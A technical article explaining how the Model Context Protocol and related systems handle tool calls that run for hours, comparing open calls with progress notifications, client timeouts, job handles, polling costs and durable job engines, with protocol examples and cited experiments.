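# Long-running and asynchronous tool operations in agent protocols

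## How an agent calls a tool, and what changes when the work takes hours

An AI agent is a language model that an application runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the application carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Many of these actions happen in other programs, such as a database, a code repository or a company's test system. An agent protocol is a shared set of rules for the messages between the application and those programs. Most calls return within seconds, so the simplest approach is to send a request and wait. Some calls start work that runs for minutes or hours, which is known as a long-running operation. The handling is asynchronous when the caller can do something else and collect the result later.

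The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, began with calls in which the caller waits for the result. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of 28 July 2026, the maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build for it. The maintainers added a dedicated feature for long-running work in November 2025 and replaced it eight months later, so any description of how MCP handles such work needs a date.

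### Host, client, server and model

The host is the application a person uses, such as Visual Studio Code or Claude Desktop. It runs the model, or reaches it over a network, and keeps the conversation. The host contains one client for each server, and the client sends the protocol requests. The server offers tools and carries out the work. It may be a small program that reads files on the same computer, or an internet service like the one the error-monitoring company Sentry runs.

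According to the Model Context Protocol project's introductory overview, the host intercepts the model's tool call, routes it to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. The model never contacts the server itself. It runs only when the host gives it text and stops once it has produced its reply, so another part of the system has to wait for the tool's result.

In the Model Context Protocol (2025) architecture of March 2025, the host also controls which connections its clients may make, enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorisation decisions. Later revisions changed the messages considerably, but Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* page for the redesigned protocol keeps the same division into host, client and server. Most people can therefore see the work a server is doing for them only through the host.

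### One short call

Suppose a person asks for tomorrow's weather in Oslo. The client has already sent each server a `tools/list` request, and the host has merged the answers into one catalogue, in which every tool has a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model reads the catalogue and picks a forecast tool. The client then sends the server a tool call, which without its metadata looks like this:

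```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_forecast",
    "arguments": { "city": "Oslo" }
  }
}
```

The format is JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for how one program calls a named procedure in another. The server looks up the forecast and sends a response with the same `id`, containing either a result or an error. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its answer to the person.

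The `id` makes this message a request and matches the response to it. A client may not give the same `id` to two requests that are both still waiting for a response. JSON-RPC also has notifications, which have no `id` and which the receiver must not reply to. A server can use them to report progress, but it cannot learn from the protocol whether they arrived.

Before July 2026, a client had to open with an `initialize` exchange to agree on a protocol version with the server and share which features each side supported. The July 2026 revision removed that exchange and made the protocol stateless, meaning that each request now carries this information. An operator can therefore run many copies of a server and let any copy answer any request. But a job can outlast a single request, and the copy that receives a later question about it may not be the copy that started it. The draft specification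 of the Model Context Protocol therefore requires anything that spans several requests, including long-running tasks, to have an explicit identifier that the client sends each time.

MCP messages travel in one of two ways. With the stdio transport, the host launches the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges text with it over standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently, usually elsewhere, and can serve many clients. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* specification, the client sends every request as its own HTTP POST. The server can reply with a single JSON object, which suits the weather forecast, or it can hold the response open as a stream, send progress notifications during the work, and finish with the result. Each stream carries the response to only one request and normally closes after the server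 sends the result.

### The same call when the work takes three hours

Now suppose that a developer asks an agent to move a company's code off an outdated runtime. The agent runs in a host on the developer's laptop and calls a migration tool on a remote server. The server has several repositories to get through. For each one it analyses the dependencies, rewrites the code and runs the tests, and the whole job takes about three hours. After 40 minutes the developer, who is the agent's owner, closes the laptop and goes home. The host and the client go to sleep with the machine. The server has finished one repository, has half rewritten a second, and has two hours and twenty minutes of work ahead of it. (With a local stdio server the migration would simply have paused when the lid closed.)

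The connection may well fail before the lid closes. Requests usually pass through proxies and gateways between client and server, and many of these cut off a connection that stays open too long or carries no data. Clients also set their own limits. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* page, which describes the current feature for long-running work, puts the practical limit for a blocking call at a few seconds in many settings. The page promotes the maintainers' own alternative, and some connections last far longer than that, but a plain three-hour call works only if every machine along the route keeps the connection open the whole time.

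If the connection fails, the result may be lost. Surbhi Bansal and Luca Chang described this problem in October 2025 in *SEP-1686*, the Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) that led to MCP's first task feature. They pointed out that a client at that time could not ask a server for the status of a tool call or fetch the result of a call that had already finished. A client that missed the answer had to call the tool again. This takes a second for a weather forecast but another three hours for the migration, and if the first run is still going, two migrations may be editing the same repositories.

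Even when the connection holds, the developer cannot ask the agent about anything else during a tool call if the host waits for the call to finish before returning control to the model. An Amazon team that had put code-migration tools behind MCP wanted to run them in the background for this reason. Delays also spread from agent to agent. Bansal and Chang report that this happened in one of Amazon's internal systems for answering customer questions, where agents had to wait for slower agents to finish.

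When a server goes silent, a client that is only listening cannot tell whether the server is busy with a large repository, the server has crashed, or its last message got lost. Progress notifications reduce this uncertainty while they keep arriving, but if they stop, the client cannot tell why. Bansal and Chang reported this problem with a deep-research tool, which sends several agents through rounds of searching before it returns a report. Its users could not always tell whether it was still running.

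### How long the work gets

SEP-1686 describes Amazon customers in healthcare and the life sciences who wanted to use MCP for software that analyses molecules and predicts drug interactions. One job passes hundreds of thousands of data points through several models and can take several hours, so a retry can mean repeating hours of work. Bansal and Chang expected these customers to give up on MCP and stay with their existing platforms if it didn't support such jobs. Amazon's own migration tools take from minutes to hours, depending on how much code they have to change and check. Developers had provided one tool to create each job and another to look it up, but this relied on the model to keep track of the job and check on it, which it did unreliably.

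Amazon's test infrastructure had a different problem. A full run includes thousands of test cases, along with integration tests and performance benchmarks. As a single tool call, it would last for hours and time out on one side or the other. Even if the call didn't time out, it would return nothing until the end, so an agent could not start on a failure from the first ten minutes until the last test had finished. The agent needs partial results early, so a mechanism that reliably delivers only the final result would not be enough.

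These accounts all come from one company, with some identities removed, in a document arguing for a change. They establish that the need exists in production systems, but not how many tool calls run this long.

People can give agents increasingly long tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported for the evaluation organisation METR that public models were rapidly improving at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. One of METR's measures is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page lists GPT-5, added in August 2025, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Since May 2026, the page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours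 are unreliable with METR's current tasks, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, and METR warns against reading it as the time the agent spends working. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. Longer horizons are only loosely connected with slow tools. An agent that can take on a day's worth of engineering will have more occasion to start builds, test runs and migrations on other machines, and a faster model doesn't shorten those. A 50% horizon also means that the agent fails half the tasks of that length, which is a good reason for someone to check its progress before the end.

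### What a supervisor needs

While the migration runs, someone has to be responsible for it. This may be the owner on the way home with a phone, a colleague who maintains one of the repositories, or a security team that has noticed a burst of changes. Any of them needs to know that the work exists, see its state, intervene, and confirm that it stopped.

The owner knows that the migration exists, but the colleague may see only unexplained edits and, if the only record of the job is an identifier stored on a sleeping laptop, has no obvious place to look. A status label such as "working" helps, but a supervisor also has to be able to tell whether the job is making progress, is stuck, or has paused because the server has a question for the user (which MCP calls an elicitation). For the migration, the supervisor also needs to know which repositories the server has already changed.

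Intervening can mean answering that question, taking a repository off the list, or cancelling the whole job. Cancelling the job doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. In MCP's current task feature, a server acknowledges a cancel request but doesn't have to stop. If a colleague assumes the acknowledgement means the job has ended and starts repairing the half-rewritten repository by hand, the server may still be writing to it.

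### Four ways to handle the wait

The client can keep the original call open for the full three hours while the server sends progress reports down the response stream. The server can offer ordinary tools that start a job, check on it and fetch its result, and leave the job to an outside system such as a build service. It can instead answer the call at once with a task ID, a durable handle that the client uses to poll (repeatedly request) the task's state until it completes, fails or is cancelled. Or the client can register a webhook in advance, which is a web address where the server sends a message when something changes.

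Engineers can combine these methods. For example, a server may issue a task ID for a job that runs in an outside build service, and it may send notifications so the client doesn't have to poll.

### The MCP revisions that matter

MCP names each revision by its date. Old revisions do not vanish when a new one appears, since hosts and servers upgrade at their own pace, and the maintainers warned in July 2026 that developers who relied on session identifiers would have some work to do. For long-running operations these dates matter:

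- **5 November 2024.** The first revision. Remote servers use an older HTTP transport, which MCP has since deprecated.
- **26 March 2025.** Streamable HTTP replaces that transport. MCP is still a stateful protocol with sessions.
- **25 November 2025.** Tasks enter the core protocol as an experimental feature, on the basis of SEP-1686.
- **28 July 2026.** MCP becomes stateless. The Model Context Protocol changelog for this revision records the end of sessions and of the means to resume a broken response stream: a client that loses the stream has to send its request again as a new one. Tasks move out of the core into an optional extension, with polling in place of a call that blocked until the result was ready. The maintainers explained in the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate that production use had brought up enough redesign to justify the move.

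## Keeping the call open and reporting progress

The simplest way to run the three-hour migration is to handle it like the weather forecast, with one request and a response stream that stays open until the result arrives. Progress notifications let the host show the developer how the migration is progressing instead of just a spinner. Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2024), part of MCP's first revision, describes progress tracking for long-running operations.

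### The case for one open call

When a server keeps the call open, the connection ties the caller to the work, and the server has nothing left to manage once the call ends. If it hands out task IDs instead, it has to store each task and its result, decide how long to keep them, and stop other callers from reading them. In their 2025 proposal, Bansal and Chang warned that if the server doesn't restrict access, anyone who could guess a task ID might be able to read the result. They also recommended limiting how many tasks a caller may run at once.

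Keeping the call open suits the stateless protocol of July 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, a remote server that used to need a shared session store can now run behind a plain round-robin load balancer, which passes each new request to the next copy of the server. The copy that accepts the migration also finishes it, and the other copies need no record of it. But if an operator restarts that copy halfway through, the call breaks.

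The model makes one tool call and gets one answer, so it doesn't have to keep track of a job number or decide when to check again. The developer sees each change when the server reports it, without waiting for the next poll.

Whether an open call blocks the conversation depends on the host. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, moves a tool call to the background if it is still running after two minutes. The model receives a local task ID and continues working, and the host passes it the result when the call finishes. This requires no changes to the server. The background task ends when the developer exits the session, and calls made by subagents never move to the background.

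A server can handle even a job in an outside build service within a single open call by starting the job, polling the service itself and returning the result. Bansal and Chang disliked this because it produces servers that exist only to poll other systems. That is a real drawback, but the tool then works with any client that can wait long enough. Anything more elaborate is hard to justify for a four-minute test run with the developer watching.

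### How progress notifications work

A client that wants progress reports puts a progress token in the metadata of its request. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2026), the token is a string or an integer of the client's choosing, and no two active requests may share one. If the migration covers six repositories, the request could look like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
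Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: migrate_project

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "migrate_project",
    "arguments": { "project": "storefront" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "LaptopHost",
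        "version": "3.2"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "progressToken": "migration-12",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

The headers repeat parts of the body so that a gateway can route the request without reading it. The server answers with an event stream and, after 40 minutes, sends this notification down it:

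```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/progress",
  "params": {
    "progressToken": "migration-12",
    "progress": 1.3,
    "total": 6,
    "message": "Rewriting accounts: 41 of 82 files"
  }
}
```

The client uses the token to match the report to its request. `progress` is the amount done so far, `total` is the amount expected, and both may be fractions. Here the server has finished one repository and counts half a rewrite as 0.3 of the next. `message` is text for a person to read. Each notification must have a higher `progress` value than the one before, so the next value could be 1.31 but not 1.3.

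If the laptop stays awake for the full three hours, the stream ends with the response to request 12:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Migrated 6 repositories. Two tests fail in search."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Sometimes the total is unknown, for example because the server discovers more repositories only as it analyses dependencies. The server can then omit `total` and send a rising count, such as the number of files it has rewritten. The host can show that the count is growing, but it can't calculate a percentage or estimate a finishing time.

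A progress token is only a request for reports. The server may send none or choose how often to send them, although both sides should limit the rate to prevent flooding. The notifications must stop when the request completes, so under these rules a server that immediately returns a task ID can't use them to report progress on the work that follows.

In the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, either side could send progress notifications, because servers could also make requests of clients (Model Context Protocol, *Progress*, 2025). The current rules on message patterns forbid servers to initiate requests, so progress notifications now go only from server to client (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

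Some proxies buffer a response before passing it on, so half an hour of progress updates may arrive all at once. The Model Context Protocol transport rules recommend a header, `X-Accel-Buffering: no`, that tells proxies such as nginx not to buffer the response. They also encourage servers to send occasional comment lines on long-lived streams so that nothing along the route closes the connection for inactivity. Clients must ignore the content of these comments, so they don't count as progress reports.

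### Timeouts

In *How to control when timeout occurs?*, an early discussion among MCP developers, one participant explained that the client has to control the timeout because a misbehaving server may never respond. The same participant suggested extending the timeout whenever a progress update arrived, which the software did not do at the time.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) permits a call to stay open while the server reports progress. *Cancellation* recommends a timeout on every request and lets the client restart the clock at each progress notification, because progress "implies that work is actually happening". It also recommends a maximum total time regardless of progress, in case a faulty server keeps reporting and never finishes. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, applies both limits in its support for MCP tasks. Each request gets 60 seconds,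 progress restarts that clock, and by default the whole operation has to finish within five minutes.

If each progress notification resets a 60-second timeout, the three-hour migration needs about 180 notifications, each with a higher progress value than the last. If one repository's tests run for ten minutes and report nothing until the end, the server still has to keep increasing the value to prevent a timeout.

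When a request times out, the client should cancel it and stop waiting. In the July 2026 revision, a client using HTTP cancels by closing the response stream, which the server must treat as a cancellation. A timeout that is too short can therefore stop a healthy migration. Many connections still follow the older rules, under which the client sends a separate cancellation message. According to the MCP TypeScript SDK's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, version 2 of the SDK uses the 2025 protocol unless the developer opts in to the new one.

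### Default limits, and calls that ran into them

How long a call can last depends mostly on the client's defaults, which differ between two official libraries. The MCP TypeScript SDK's *Type Alias RequestOptions* includes both of the recommended limits, but restarting the clock is off by default and there is no maximum unless the developer sets one. In the MCP Python SDK's *client* module, the read timeout is unset by default. Among the hosts, OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* page gives the limit for its coding agent Codex, and staff of the code editor Cursor described its limit in a support thread, *Agent acp*. LangChain, a library for building agents, documents the limit in its MCP adapter.

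| Client | Default limit |
|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK, version 1 | 60 seconds; progress can restart the clock if the developer turns this on |
| MCP Python SDK, version 2 | No request timeout |
| Codex | 60 seconds per tool call |
| Cursor's command-line agent | 60 seconds, whatever progress arrives |
| LangChain's MCP adapter | 5 minutes without a new event |
| Claude Code, remote server | 5 minutes without a response or progress; about 28 hours in total |
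| Claude Code, stdio server | 30 minutes without a response or progress; about 28 hours in total |

On these defaults, Codex and Cursor's command-line agent would stop waiting for the migration after one minute. A Codex user can raise this limit to three hours. Claude Code could wait for the migration to finish if the server reported progress at least every five minutes. By default, it also requires the first byte of a remote server's response within 60 seconds, so the server has to open the stream promptly. If the server sent nothing for three hours and then returned a single JSON object, the call would fail.

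Several users have hit the Cursor limit. In *ACP MCP client should reset JSON-RPC tool-call timeout on notifications/progress*, one described a tool that waits for a person to respond and sends progress every 20 to 30 seconds. The call still failed after about 60 seconds, and the time the user spent on Cursor's own approval prompt seemed to count towards the limit. A staff member confirmed that the call failed because Cursor had not enabled the TypeScript library's option to reset the timeout on progress. They said the desktop editor had the same problem, while staff in the other thread said the editor's limit is noticeably longer. In *MCP Timeout happens even when sending back updates via progress token*, a user of the desktop editor reported that a tool needing more than a few minutes timed out despite its progress updates.

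As a workaround, Cursor's staff suggested making the tool return its final result within about 60 seconds. That is sensible advice for anyone whose server has to work with hosts they don't control, but it means the migration can't run as a single open call.

Servers also limit how long a tool call can run. The database company Materialize's MCP server returns an error when a call reaches its time limit. According to Materialize's *MCP_REQUEST_TIMEOUT*, the underlying query may keep running after that. A caller who retries after the error could end up with two copies of a resource-intensive query running at once.

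### What a progress number proves

A server can send progress notifications while it does no work. The server in the Cursor report sent one every 20 to 30 seconds while it did nothing but wait for a person. Each notification showed only that some part of the server was running and could still reach the client.

Whether progress notifications show that work is continuing depends on which part of the program sends them. An example in the MCP TypeScript SDK guide sends them from inside its counting loop, so they stop if the loop gets stuck. A server that sends them from a separate timer will keep sending them after the work has hung. The client receives the same kind of message in both cases.

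The number is also a poor guide to the time remaining. The server chooses the unit, and a server that has finished five of six repositories may still have most of the work left if the sixth is the largest. The rules require `progress` to rise but let `total` change. If the server finds three more repositories, it can go from 5 of 6 to 5.5 of 9 without breaking the rules, even though the developer's progress bar drops from 83% to 61%.

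A progress report of 6 of 6 doesn't mean that the job has succeeded. Only the response to request 12 shows whether it did, and that response may be an error. A missing progress report is even weaker evidence of the outcome, because the server doesn't have to send any.

The message text is often more useful to a supervisor than the progress number, because it can name the repository that the server is changing. But it is free text, and the server sends it only to the client that made the call, so the colleague who maintains `accounts` cannot subscribe to it.

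### Would a better transport be enough?

Bansal and Chang objected to relying on progress notifications because, once they stop, a client cannot tell whether the server is still doing heavy computation or the request has been lost. Other MCP contributors had proposed improving the connection through better recovery from failures, clearer rules for retries and changes to how streams work over HTTP. Bansal and Chang considered these improvements valuable but insufficient, because a retry at the transport level can confirm that the connection works but not that the server is still executing a particular request.

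Silence on an open call is ambiguous largely because the rules allow a server to send nothing while it works. If MCP required a heartbeat for every open request, say every 30 seconds, two minutes of silence would be strong evidence of a fault. The July 2026 transport makes heartbeats easier to build, since each response stream now belongs to a single request. A server whose migration process had hung could still send heartbeats, but a task record has the same weakness, since it can still read "working" after the worker has crashed. Polling does let the client choose when to check, and a missing response is then informative. But for distinguishing slow work from work that has stopped, tasks offer a smaller advantage than the proposal suggests.

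Bansal and Chang also argued that a host needs information about the type of call to determine whether to block, show a spinner or let the user carry on. Claude Code's two-minute rule works without that information. Their point about stdio is stronger. The transport proposals changed only HTTP, and stdio has no equivalent place to add such features, so developers would have to solve the same problem twice. A local server can still go silent even though there are no proxies between it and the host.

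A better transport can't keep the call open after the developer closes the laptop, because heartbeats can't reach a sleeping client. To deliver a missed result when the client reconnects, the server would have to store it, record which client it belongs to and decide when to delete it. The open call was supposed to avoid storing this state, so a transport that could handle the migration would effectively be a task system. The Model Context Protocol maintainers instead dropped stream resumption in July 2026.

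## Leaving the wait to ordinary tools and outside job systems

Many existing systems, such as build services and workflow engines, keep a record of every job, which clients can look up even if they were disconnected while it ran. If a server exposes these records through ordinary tools, the protocol needs no special feature for long jobs. Either the model decides when to check a job, or a conventional program checks it and calls the model only when there is something to read.

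### Start, status and result

Bansal and Chang describe how a server can split one slow tool into three. For the migration, these could be `start_migration`, `get_migration_status` and `get_migration_result`. The model calls the first, and the server starts the job and answers immediately:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 21,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
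        "type": "text",
        "text": "Started migration mig_7f3a9c. Expect about 3 hours."
      }
    ],
    "structuredContent": { "job_id": "mig_7f3a9c" },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

To check on the job, the model passes the same string back as an argument. Without its metadata, the request looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 22,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
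    "name": "get_migration_status",
    "arguments": { "job_id": "mig_7f3a9c" }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the job and replies that one of six repositories is finished. Once the job's status changes to finished, the model calls the third tool with the same ID. The protocol handles these as unrelated short calls, and only the server and the model link them to one job.

The main advantage is compatibility. The client only has to support tool calls, so the pattern works under every revision of MCP. Each call returns within seconds, so the migration would run even from Cursor's command-line agent, despite its one-minute limit. The server's developers can also add whatever tools the job needs. Amazon's test platform has one that reads a chosen range of log lines, and a migration server could have one that shows the files changed so far and another that takes a repository off the list.

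Agents can monitor short jobs themselves. *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work* (2026) describes agents that submitted scientific simulations to a computing cluster and had tools for reading job status and logs. The agents commonly checked the status twice, to confirm that a job had gone from pending to running, and sometimes read a log more than once. With a three-hour job, the model has to keep checking long after the job starts.

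### Handles in place of sessions

The MCP maintainers recommended the same pattern for server state in general when they removed sessions in July 2026. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026; SEP-2567) explains why sessions had worked badly. A server could tie a shopping basket or a browser to the client's session, but the protocol never defined when a session began or ended. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop hosts kept one open for as long as the application ran, so the server's developers could not predict how long the basket would last.

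Under SEP-2567, the server offers a `create_basket` tool that returns a `basket_id`, and the model passes this ID to `add_item` and `checkout`. Alexander calls such an identifier a handle. Handles are ordinary strings in tool results and arguments, and MCP has no special type for them. Several widely used servers already worked this way. GitHub's, for example, returns a pull request number that later calls use to update or merge the pull request.

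Few servers had to change. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, Alexander found that 90% never referred to the session ID and only 2.5% stored application state under it.

Handles are also more flexible than sessions, which gave the model exactly one basket and one browser. With handles, an agent that directs several subagents can give them all the same basket and let each create its own browser. The Model Context Protocol maintainers think handles are often more powerful than hidden session state, because the model can reason about a handle and pass it from one tool to another. The handle also becomes part of the chat transcript, since it appears in a tool result. If the host saves chats and makes them available on the developer's phone, the developer can reopen the conversation there and ask about `mig_7f3a9c`.

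People who should not control the job may also see the transcript, so Alexander advises checking the caller's authorisation on every call. A server without authentication has to treat the handle as a password, which should have at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. The creation tool's description should state how long the state lasts, because the model may never receive the server's other documentation.

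Alexander also recommends an error that clearly identifies an expired handle, so that the model can create a new one. This works for a basket, but restarting the migration takes far more work, so its error should also include the outcome of the first run.

A migration also differs from a basket in that it changes between calls to the server, while a basket stays as the model left it. A handle lets the model find the job again but doesn't prompt the model to check on it.

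### Invented job names and agents that stop checking

Alexander argues that current models reliably carry identifiers such as file paths and commit hashes through a conversation. But Bansal and Chang report that, in Amazon's code-migration tools, one team had to debug a model that invented job names if it had not listed the existing jobs first.

These accounts are compatible. Copying an identifier from the conversation is easier than recalling one that isn't there, and a model is more likely to guess when names are descriptive, like `storefront-migration`. Opaque IDs make guessing less dangerous, since an invented ID will almost certainly match nothing, while a guessed name could match the wrong job. A server can also offer a tool that lists the caller's jobs. The list matters most after compaction, when the host summarises a long conversation to make room. If the summary leaves out the ID,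 the migration continues but the model can't check its status without the list.

Amazon split its deep-research tool into one tool that created a report and another that fetched it. The agent sometimes called the second tool once, said it was "waiting", and ended its turn. It could not resume until the user sent another message. The time of collection was also unpredictable, which made it hard to decide how long the server should keep the report. Adding a `wait` tool kept the turn going but stopped the model from doing anything else while it waited.

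Part of the problem is that many hosts treat a turn as either running or finished. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 production sessions of coding agents and found that the median session spent 20% of its lifetime running the model or tools. Some of the remaining time was spent waiting for a person or a subagent. The paper recommends an explicit waiting state that records, where possible, what should wake the agent or when. A host with such a state could itself resume the deep-research agent.

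Newer models may make these mistakes less often than the unnamed models Bansal and Chang described in October 2025, but their objection about the host would still apply. One server may split a job into three tools and another into five, with different names and arguments, and nothing in the protocol marks which tool reports the status. A host therefore has to be programmed for each server before it can take over the polling. The Model Context Protocol Tasks extension standardises these calls so that any client that supports it can do the polling.

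### The cost of polling through the model

Each time the model checks on the migration, the host sends it the whole conversation again. Providers cache the part they have already processed and charge a reduced rate for rereading it. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analysed two public collections of real coding-agent sessions, which averaged 99,000 and 140,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per session. In the longest sessions, rereading cached context accounted for up to 73% of the total cost.

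Suppose that the conversation holds 100,000 tokens when the migration starts, and that the model checks once a minute for three hours. Park and colleagues give the price of cached input for Claude Sonnet 5.5, bought through Amazon's cloud, as $0.11 per million tokens:

- 180 checks × 100,000 tokens = 18 million tokens
- 18 million tokens × $0.11 per million = $1.98

On Claude Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much, the total is $3.96. Each check also lengthens the conversation. If a call and its reply add 200 tokens, the model rereads about 136,000 tokens on the last check, and the total on Sonnet rises to 21.2 million tokens, or $2.33, excluding the smaller charges for new text.

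A host that polls without the model can make the same 180 requests without using any tokens. It calls the model once, to read the result. By then the provider has probably discarded the cached conversation, so this call may be billed at the full input price of $2.20 per million tokens. It would then cost $0.22, about a tenth of the cost of polling through the model.

A team that runs one three-hour migration a week could ignore the two dollars it costs to check on it. The expense matters more when hundreds of agents are waiting or when jobs last for days. Checking less often may not reduce it. Checking every ten minutes takes only 18 checks, but if the provider discards the cache between them, each one is billed at full price. The total on Sonnet is then $3.96, twice as much as checking every minute.

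Another option is backoff, where the agent waits longer after each check that finds no change. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) warns that this may delay detection after a long quiet period. If the agent starts at one minute and doubles the interval each time, it checks after 127 minutes and then after 255, so it would notice the finished migration 75 minutes late. Capping the interval shortens this delay but requires more checks.

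*The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) compares ways of waiting in a simulation of 400 runs. Its authors work for Corvic AI, whose agents coordinate through a shared task board. An agent that has to wait writes a note on the board and ends its turn, and a second model wakes it when the right event occurs. In the simulation, a small model had to wait for a job and then report the code the job returned. The table gives the average tokens per task.

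| Who checks | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model every 15 minutes, with full history | 273 | 925 | 6,169 | 152,025 |
| Model every 15 minutes, with current status only | 198 | 626 | 2,089 | 11,881 |
| Ordinary script, which then calls the model once | 203 | 204 | 202 | 212 |
| Corvic's board design | 915 | 922 | 947 | 923 |

The job was trivial and the conversations were tiny, so a real agent would use far more tokens. But the growth with time follows from the design. With full history, every check adds text that the model has to reread at all later checks, so total token use rises roughly with the square of the number of checks. The script's token use stays flat, and it used less than a quarter of the tokens of Corvic's own design, a result that is more persuasive because it comes from Corvic. Hunt and colleagues conclude that the board is useful for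 other reasons, such as providing a record that people and other agents can read.

### Experiments on waiting and late results

Models and scripts also differ in how well they wait. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 monitoring tasks in simulated web applications, such as watching a code repository until it reached 2,000 stars. One version of the agent had a `sleep` tool, which let the model choose how long to pause before checking the page again. The other had a `wait_for` tool, in which ordinary code compared the page with an earlier copy every second and called the model only when the page changed.

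When the tasks lasted up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69 of the 100 with `wait_for` and 56 with `sleep`. The median cost was $0.48 with `wait_for` and $4.65 with `sleep`. Most of the failures with `sleep` happened because agents gave up before the event, much like Amazon's deep-research agent. In the logs from the shorter, ten-minute version, agents paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all. Some of the extra cost therefore came from poorly chosen intervals, and a status tool could reduce it by suggesting when to check next. The frequent checks did help the `sleep` agent react sooner in the longer tasks, by about 16 seconds at the median.

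Only GPT-5.4 completed more tasks with `wait_for`. In the ten-minute version, two weaker models did about equally well with either tool, although `wait_for` still halved their costs.

An agent that does other work while it waits has to keep track of which results are still missing. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 models with 712 cases. Each case combined two or three independent tasks, and every tool returned its result after a delay. A good agent would switch to another task during the delay and return when the result arrived. The best model, GPT-4.1, nearly always picked the right tools but completed every task correctly in 38% of cases. Weaker models often took the next step in a task before the previous result had arrived, and sometimes made up the missing values. An agent that moved ahead too early in the migration could deploy code that the server had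 not finished rewriting.

A case counted as a failure if any part of it went wrong, for whatever reason, so that 38% doesn't measure the harm done by delay. But Shi and colleagues found that models scored worse with delayed results than with immediate ones. The newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

Software can take over this bookkeeping. In earlier work such as AsyncLM (December 2024), the model continued writing while its function calls ran, but such systems often required changes to the model or to the way it calls functions. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, avoided both with a system called AsyncFC:

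1. The model calls a function, and AsyncFC starts it in the background and immediately returns a placeholder.
2. The model continues, and can use the placeholder as an argument in a later call.
3. AsyncFC holds back any call that depends on an unfinished one.
4. When a result is ready, AsyncFC adds it to the conversation before the model's next turn. If the model can't continue without a result, it can ask to wait for it.

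GPT-5.6 Sol with AsyncFC solved 79.3% of 300 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, compared with 79.0% without it, and finished 1.4 times as fast. A model can evidently work with a result it doesn't have yet if other software enforces the order of the calls. But the benchmark's function calls were much shorter than a three-hour job, and the experiment did not test whether a placeholder survives compaction or closing the laptop.

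After a long wait, the agent also has to remember what it was doing. Hunt and colleagues tested whether an agent could resume from a short note to itself instead of its full history. This worked only when the note listed the facts the agent needed. For the migration, the agent should record which repositories are included and what the developer wanted done afterwards, as well as the job ID.

### Job systems that keep the state

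Model providers run job systems of their own, because a single answer from a reasoning model can take several minutes. OpenAI calls its version background mode. A developer adds `"background": true` to a request, and the interface returns an ID while the model works. The developer's program then requests the response by that ID. A status of `queued` or `in_progress` means that the work is unfinished, and any other status is final. The core of the Python example in OpenAI's documentation is a short loop:

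```python
while resp.status in {"queued", "in_progress"}:
    sleep(2)
    resp = client.responses.retrieve(resp.id)
```

Over three hours this loop would send about 5,400 requests without a model reading any of the replies. Background mode also has a cancel call. A program that loses its connection can resume the stream after the last event it received, if the developer asked for streaming at the start. For customers whose contracts forbid data retention, OpenAI stores the response for only about ten minutes.

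The German company Aleph Alpha offers a similar feature, described in *Async Jobs*. The server accepts the request and returns a temporary ID, which the client uses to check the status. The finished response contains a different, permanent ID, so a program that needs the result later should store the permanent one.

These interfaces run models, so they suit the deep-research tool better than the migration. An MCP server could start the research as a background response and give the agent its ID as a handle. A durable workflow engine is a better fit for a job with many steps. Engines such as AWS Step Functions and Temporal record the progress of each run, so a run can continue after a machine fails. With Step Functions, the MCP server starts an execution and receives an identifier, which it later passes to `DescribeExecution` to get a status such as `RUNNING`, `SUCCEEDED` or `FAILED`.

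Bansal and Chang see a benefit in wrapping such systems because the engine already stores the state, logs and results, and the company's existing monitoring continues to work. A colleague with access to the engine can find the migration there without needing the developer's laptop or the agent's conversation.

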